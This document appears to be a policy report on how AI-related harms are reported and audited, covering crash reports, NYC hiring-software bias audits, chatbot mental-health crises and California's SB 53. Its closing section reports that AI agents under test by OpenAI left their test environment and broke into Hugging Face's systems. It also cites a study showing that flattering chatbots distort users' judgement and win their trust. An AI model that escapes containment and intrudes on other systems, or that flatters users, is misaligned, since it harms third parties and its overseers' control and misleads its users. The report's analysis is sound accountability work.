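Tesla has made heavy use of its right to claim confidentiality, including for crash narratives. Without the narrative, a reader may learn that Autopilot was on and that somebody died, but not whether the Tesla ran a red light or was hit while waiting at one. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to work from redacted federal records when they identified three more deadly crashes in November. (FSD, or "Full Self-Driving", is Tesla's more advanced assistance system, which still needs an attentive driver.)

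The fields that companies cannot redact are still useful. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, noted that Tesla had filed four more reports on crashes involving its automated driving system. One was classified as a collision involving a remote operator.

A description of a crash on a public road rarely contains a trade secret, though companies may have good reason to keep a software version secret. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to rarely, if ever, treat crash descriptions as confidential. Waymo competes in the same market and publishes its descriptions, which supports this view. NHTSA says federal law limits what it can release, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential.

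In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Tesla's own safety figures are much less informative than Waymo's. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a national average of about one every 702,000 miles. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. Tesla also counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national figure includes milder ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer.

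### California's disengagement reports

California tried to measure the safety of self-driving cars before there were enough crashes to compare. From the mid-2010s, it required companies testing on its roads to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. Companies also reported their mileage, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

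The resulting rankings were misleading. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,000 miles, but over 1.45 million miles. Few people in the industry thought Baidu had the better system. A company could improve its rate by testing on easy roads, and companies differed in which interventions they counted.

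Counting disengagements could also make testing more dangerous. A careful safety driver takes over early, but this adds a disengagement to the company's record. The driver may avoid that by waiting to see whether the car will cope, which puts everyone nearby at greater risk. Surgeons had a similar incentive when they could improve their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients.

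In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would replace disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic. These events are better measures because they describe what the car did and depend less on how cautious the human driver was.

### Why crashes are easier to report than other AI failures

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Two people who look at a dented car will usually agree that there was a crash under this definition. The definition also doesn't depend on who was at fault, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by blaming the other driver.

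The definition leaves out harm caused without an impact. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a patient could die, but the company need not report it under the order unless something gets hit. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA has also refused to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It may deal with some of these problems through rules on how the cars must behave, which were being prepared in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

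People outside the company learn of most crashes that hurt someone. The other driver files a claim for compensation, the police write a report and the hospital keeps a record, and investigators can match the times and places in these documents to the car's data. They rarely doubt that the car was involved, though they may disagree about whether its software was at fault.

Bad medical advice from a chatbot seldom leaves the kind of evidence a car crash does, and even a user who suspects the chatbot has to show that she would have acted differently without it. A duty to report known incidents would miss most of these cases unless somebody also had a duty to look for them.

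## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Job applicants rejected by hiring software can seldom tell whether it treated them unfairly, because they see only their own results. Bias usually shows only when someone compares the results of many applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have that comparison made. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial software.

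### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same program does not.

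An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates ten business days' notice of the tool, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Wright and colleagues explain that the employer has to offer an alternative to the software only where another law requires one, for example because of a disability. A note from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), overstates this by describing a right to "opt out" of the software.

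The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants can complain to the department, but the law gives them no right to sue. It also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly in its audit, although separate laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

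impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software passes 500 men and 450 women to the next stage. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. This is above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, under which a lower ratio is generally evidence of a discriminatory effect.

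Now suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor must disclose how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. They could change the result a great deal:

| Assumption about the 200 | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 450 of 1,000 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 450 of 1,200 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
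| All women, all selected | 650 of 1,200 | 54.2% | 1.08 |

In the last row women have the higher rate, so the auditor would report a ratio of 1 for women and 0.92 for men.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied the same method to real audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where an audit gave the number missing, the researchers worked out how low each ratio could have been. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was still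 28%.

The ratio has another weakness when software gives candidates a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then counts how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose the software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit would not show this.

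An employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data instead, as they did for 16% of the audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios calculated from those scores couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

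### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job seeker might. The students searched each of 391 employers' websites and pages on two job sites for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers. They ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

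The researchers could not say that any of the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit were breaking the law, because some possible explanations were lawful and others were not. An employer might not use software the law covers, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit and be withholding it. It might have sent notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. The audit might also be online somewhere the students didn't look.

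Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't identify any that don't. Outsiders also don't know how many employers use covered tools. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. The law did change some behaviour, since one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply.

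Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, but employers may have published mainly the good results. In a related set of interviews, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

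Withholding a bad audit can be rational. The fine for not posting one is at most $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Some employers still publish bad results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a small group can have a low one by chance, so this figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

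Wright and colleagues recommend keeping all audits in one public repository and defining covered tools by their purpose, so that an employer can't escape the law by describing its hiring process differently. It would also help if employers that use no covered tool had to declare so, as self-driving car companies once had to tell the federal regulator when they had no crashes to report. The city could then punish a false declaration, which is easier than proving a breach from the absence of a published audit.

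### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint route by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general helpline. Operators routed three calls correctly, sent eight callers to the state labour department, which does not enforce the law, and told one to complain to the employer. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring software.

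Bad routing alone can't explain why there were so few complaints. If real callers fared as badly as the test callers, two complaints might represent about eight attempts, which is still tiny for a city of more than eight million people. Most potential complaints are probably lost before anyone tries to file one, because an applicant has to know that software assessed her, that the employer should have had it audited, and that the employer didn't. The notice is supposed to tell her that software was used, but an employer that breaks the law may not send one.

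The department had also reviewed 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. A formal investigation might not confirm all of them, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

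All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not show how many employers broke the law by publishing nothing, which may be the bigger problem.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts many of these bias audits. The department promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for its staff, better tracking of complaints, and closer reviews of audits with help from the technology office. It also said it would interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers to expect stricter enforcement.

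But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it might review some. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it waits for complaints and receives one a year.

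Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department can enforce the law proactively but rarely does. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department defended its approach by citing limited resources.

### Auditors whom factories chose and paid

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Large online platforms also choose and pay their own auditors under EU law. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters, and whether regulators can fix it, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

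Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards: auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories shopped around for auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of doing the work properly. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

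*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half the factories under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Usual system | New system |
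|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

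To check how honest the usual system was, the researchers also sent engineers to re-measure pollution at some of the factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A reading just below the limit makes a factory appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

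Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives and not from hiring better auditors.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator usually saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. A factory slightly over the limit therefore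 had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor reported its pollution accurately.

The result for honesty is stronger than the result for pollution. Part of the measured fall in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. The fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The experiment also tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

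### What would work for AI audits

The first two changes would transfer easily because they don't depend on what the auditor measures. New York City could charge each employer a fixed fee, put the money in a pool and assign the auditors itself. Assignments might have to last several years, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works.

Re-checking would only partly work for these audits. A second auditor with the same applicant records could easily recalculate an impact ratio. This would catch simple errors, such as selection rates that did not match the totals in the same table, which Gerchick and colleagues found. But it would not reveal that the first auditor had chosen unrepresentative data, or that the median was the wrong cut-off.

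There is no agreed way to measure bias in hiring software, unlike pollution in Gujarat, where the engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results, and a bonus for accuracy might only reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker would do. The problem is worse for audits of frontier developers, where the auditor may have to judge whether a safety plan is adequate.

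One way around this is to test auditors on cases where the regulator already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A city could give auditors a copy of a hiring program with a deliberately added bias, and stop assigning work to those who missed it. This would test auditors only on faults the city had thought of, but it would at least identify those who weren't looking for faults.

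AI auditors also have a harder time getting access than pollution auditors, who can put a probe in the chimney. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the vendor holds the model and its training data. Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors, so an auditor may have to work with whatever the vendor agrees to provide.

The Gujarat audits also mattered because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the factories. Local Law 144 sets no penalty when an honest audit reports an impact ratio of 0.6, so better auditors would change less in New York unless the city also set a minimum ratio or required employers to fix the tool.

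Better auditors would not solve the problem of missing audits either. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the factories under the new rules filed no audit, and the rules made no clear difference to that share. The Gujarat regulator had no definitive list of the factories that owed an audit, but the researchers could work out which were eligible from its list of high-pollution plants. New York City has no comparable list of employers that use hiring software.

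## Chatbot users in mental-health crises

A chatbot developer usually keeps its users' conversations, so it can search them for signs of a crisis that no hospital or regulator would see. But it cannot easily tell whether its product made a user's condition worse, because suicides also happen without chatbots and seldom have a single cause.

### What OpenAI can see

The shares in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the third was converted the same way.

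| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, because one person can show several signs. The figures cover only a single week. With 1.2 million people talking about suicide each week, the total for a year could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to over 60 million, if they were different people each time.

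OpenAI wrote a detailed description of each kind of sign, consulted outside clinicians about the descriptions, and used a detection system to look for the signs in real conversations. Rare conditions are hard to measure this way. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide. A system that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 other users would report 150 people, or 0.15%. That matches OpenAI's estimate, yet almost half the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, but it did not publish its system's error rates with the estimates.

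The figures don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any chatbot with this many users would have many conversations about suicide even if it harmed nobody.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It gave neither the old rate nor the new one, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remain. OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 conversations on the subject, picked to include ones that were likely to go wrong. The model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77%, but because of how the conversations were picked, 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

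OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these. Comparing developers is even harder. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were for emotional support, advice or companionship, but that category is much broader than OpenAI's, and the percentage is of conversations instead of people.

### Why a rise in deaths could go unnoticed

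Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and that without it their suicide rate would be 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the American rate. The expected number of deaths is:

100,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 14,000

The actual number would vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, so the typical variation here is about 118 deaths. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 140 more deaths, but chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about one year in eight.

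A 10% rise in suicides, or 1,400 more deaths, would be nearly 12 times the typical variation and should stand out, but only if somebody knew the background rate well. The American suicide rate rose by about 4% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbot users also differ in age from the rest of the population, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more than others do.

The total number of deaths also shows only the net effect. If a chatbot contributed to 500 deaths and persuaded 500 other people to get help that saved their lives, the total would not change.

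### Studies that could detect an effect

Researchers would be more likely to detect a small effect if they focused on the people most at risk. Suppose a developer can identify 150,000 users, 1% of whom would die by suicide within a year even without the chatbot. The expected number of deaths would be 1,500, typically varying by about 39 due to chance. If the chatbot raised this group's suicide rate by 10%, there would be 150 more deaths, nearly four times that variation. That is about as many extra deaths as in the first example, but here they would be hard to attribute to chance.

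Only the developer can identify which users are in a mental-health crisis, and it doesn't know which of them have died. To find out, somebody would have to match accounts to death records. A national statistics agency could do this and give researchers only anonymous results, but many users would reasonably object to the matching itself.

Comparing heavy users with light users could mislead researchers, because a worsening illness may both keep someone up at night talking to a chatbot and raise the risk of suicide. A developer could allow a fairer comparison by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. Deaths would probably still be too rare to compare, but researchers could compare emergency hospital visits or answers to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Withholding a safeguard already known to work would be unethical, though companies often introduce changes gradually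 anyway.

Studies so far mostly measure milder outcomes than crises. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 people. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and the use of voice or text, not the amount of use, so the loneliness may have come first.

Another experiment is better evidence of cause. Stanford researchers found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Participants also came to trust such chatbots more, which gives companies a reason to keep them flattering. However, the experiment dealt with quarrels, which are very different from suicidal crises.

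Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 for whom using a chatbot may have had harmful consequences, mainly worsening delusions. They probably missed others, because doctors who don't ask about chatbot use are unlikely to record it. The records also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

### Lawsuits, complaints and press reports

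The public has learned of most possible harms through individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, according to a press release from the California State Senate. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".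 All these counts could be accurate, because a message that mentions suicide may encourage it or urge someone to call a helpline. A court would have to read what the chatbot wrote and decide how much difference it made.

A claimant in such a case generally has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to one particular death. Statistics could not show this. If a chatbot raised the suicide rate by 1%, it would account for 140 of 14,140 deaths, or about one in a hundred. The conversations are therefore the most important evidence.

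Lawsuits can also force a company to produce internal documents during discovery, but most of what the public knows about the Raine case comes from chatbot conversations the family already possessed. Discovery can also be painful for families. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial.

The case has moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026) and paused them all until the court assigned a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the claimants' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco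 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Some evidence may never come out, because companies can settle before trial. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits brought by several families.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, have revealed less. When the magazine *WIRED* asked for complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, it received about 200, covering nearly three years. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven people described delusions, paranoia or other crises. By comparison, OpenAI has estimated that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone in the middle of a delusion may not think anything is wrong, and is unlikely to file a complaint with the FTC.

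The FTC can also order companies to provide information. In September 2025 it told seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm, especially to children. The orders could produce figures from several developers at once, unlike a lawsuit against a single company, but this may take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

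Press reports have the same weakness as incident databases built from the news, since journalists hear mainly about the most dramatic cases.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was the first state law to require chatbot companies to report on suicide prevention every year. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. General assistants like ChatGPT are probably covered, since many people use them for companionship as well as for work.

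A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts must receive a notice referring her to a crisis service, such as a helpline. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

From July 2027, the company must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The office will post data from the reports online.

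The law allows the report to contain "only" this information, so it leaves out the numbers of users, deaths and injuries, how often the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, and how many people in crisis the system failed to detect. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't list the results among the items to report.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret without those figures. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people in crisis:

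| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis who get a referral | 900 | 300 |
| People in crisis it misses | 100 | 700 |
| Referrals to people who are not in crisis | 600 | 50 |
| Referrals in the yearly report | 1,500 | 350 |

A identifies three times as many people in crisis, but a reader might take its higher count to mean that its users are in more trouble or that A causes more of it. A company could also raise its count by showing the helpline number to almost everyone, which would make it look diligent without helping many more people. An earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Auditors might have noticed either problem, but the final law doesn't include the audit requirement.

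Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This remedy is stronger than New York's hiring-software law, which gives applicants no right to sue. But the claimant must show that the violation caused the injury. A company whose sound protocol failed in one conversation might also argue that it had not broken the law.

### Adam's Law

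In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law's main duties start in July 2027 and concern users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

A company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat, but the text allows either response. A company must notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. It must then also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This is an important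 protection for families who later sue, since the company might otherwise have deleted the evidence.

However, the company doesn't have to report the death to the state. The separate state law on frontier developers requires incident reports, but it is aimed at much larger disasters. Adam's Law instead relies on reports from other people. Companies must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and the Attorney General must open a complaint channel by January 2028.

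Larger companies must have their first independent audit by January 2029. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the Attorney General can get the full report only for cause. The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required the Attorney General to publish yearly findings from the audits and give researchers access to anonymised audit data, which would have helped with the studies described above.

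### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and young brother, and six people at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its software flagged the account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence, and staff reviewed it. CP24 (2026) reported that they considered telling the police but decided against it. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the company's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent plan. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that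 about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm that represents families suing OpenAI, but the company has confirmed the review and the ban.

The police might have been better able than OpenAI to assess the information, because officers had been to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once taken guns away. OpenAI had no way of knowing this, and the police did not have the information OpenAI held. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

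Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that the attacker had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). She promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct line to the Canadian police. She also said that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would have referred the attacker's first account under the new criteria.

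Some of this work seems to have begun before the shooting, since O'Leary said the consultation with outside experts took place "several months ago". She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to this account in time.

The public did not learn what the accounts contained until September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* reported it. Its reporter had read large parts of the conversations and called them far more disturbing than previously known. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

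British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting answers from OpenAI. The commissioner is investigating and ordered the company to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked a court in October to review the order. Victims' families have sued OpenAI in California, according to Urquhart's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* (2026).

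Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have protocols for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). One advocate interviewed thought the bill's value would depend on details still to be settled.

### The privacy objection

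Therapists already face a similar choice. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows her patients and has perhaps a few dozen, whereas a chatbot company has to identify dangerous people among hundreds of millions of strangers, some of whom describe violence only because they are writing fiction.

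Suppose that 1,000 of 800 million users are planning an attack. Software that flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the others would flag 900 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then cleared 95% of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, the police would still receive the names of about 4,000 harmless people, more than four for every dangerous person reported.

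A mistaken referral to the police can do serious harm, because armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who is ill and frightened. If people come to expect this, those with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring users to the police when they were a danger only to themselves.

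Canada's federal privacy law already allows some referrals, because it lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A law that compelled companies to report users would also raise the question of whether it breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by the state. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. A duty to report only credible threats against other people would be much easier to defend on that test than a duty to report every alarming conversation.

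An independent reviewer could also check decisions like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case without sending more names to the police. The reviewer could regularly examine a sample of accounts that a company flagged but did not refer, with the names removed, and judge whether staff had applied the referral threshold sensibly. The company could then reopen any case that still looked dangerous to the reviewer.

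## California's frontier AI law and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

California regulates the largest AI developers under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which is separate from its chatbot laws. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States. Its first public test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An official at the state office that receives incident reports told lawmakers that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

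### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That total includes any later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large" and have extra duties.

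| Duty | Which frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All |
| Publish a basic report on each new model | All |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Large |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | Large |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large |
| Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | Large |

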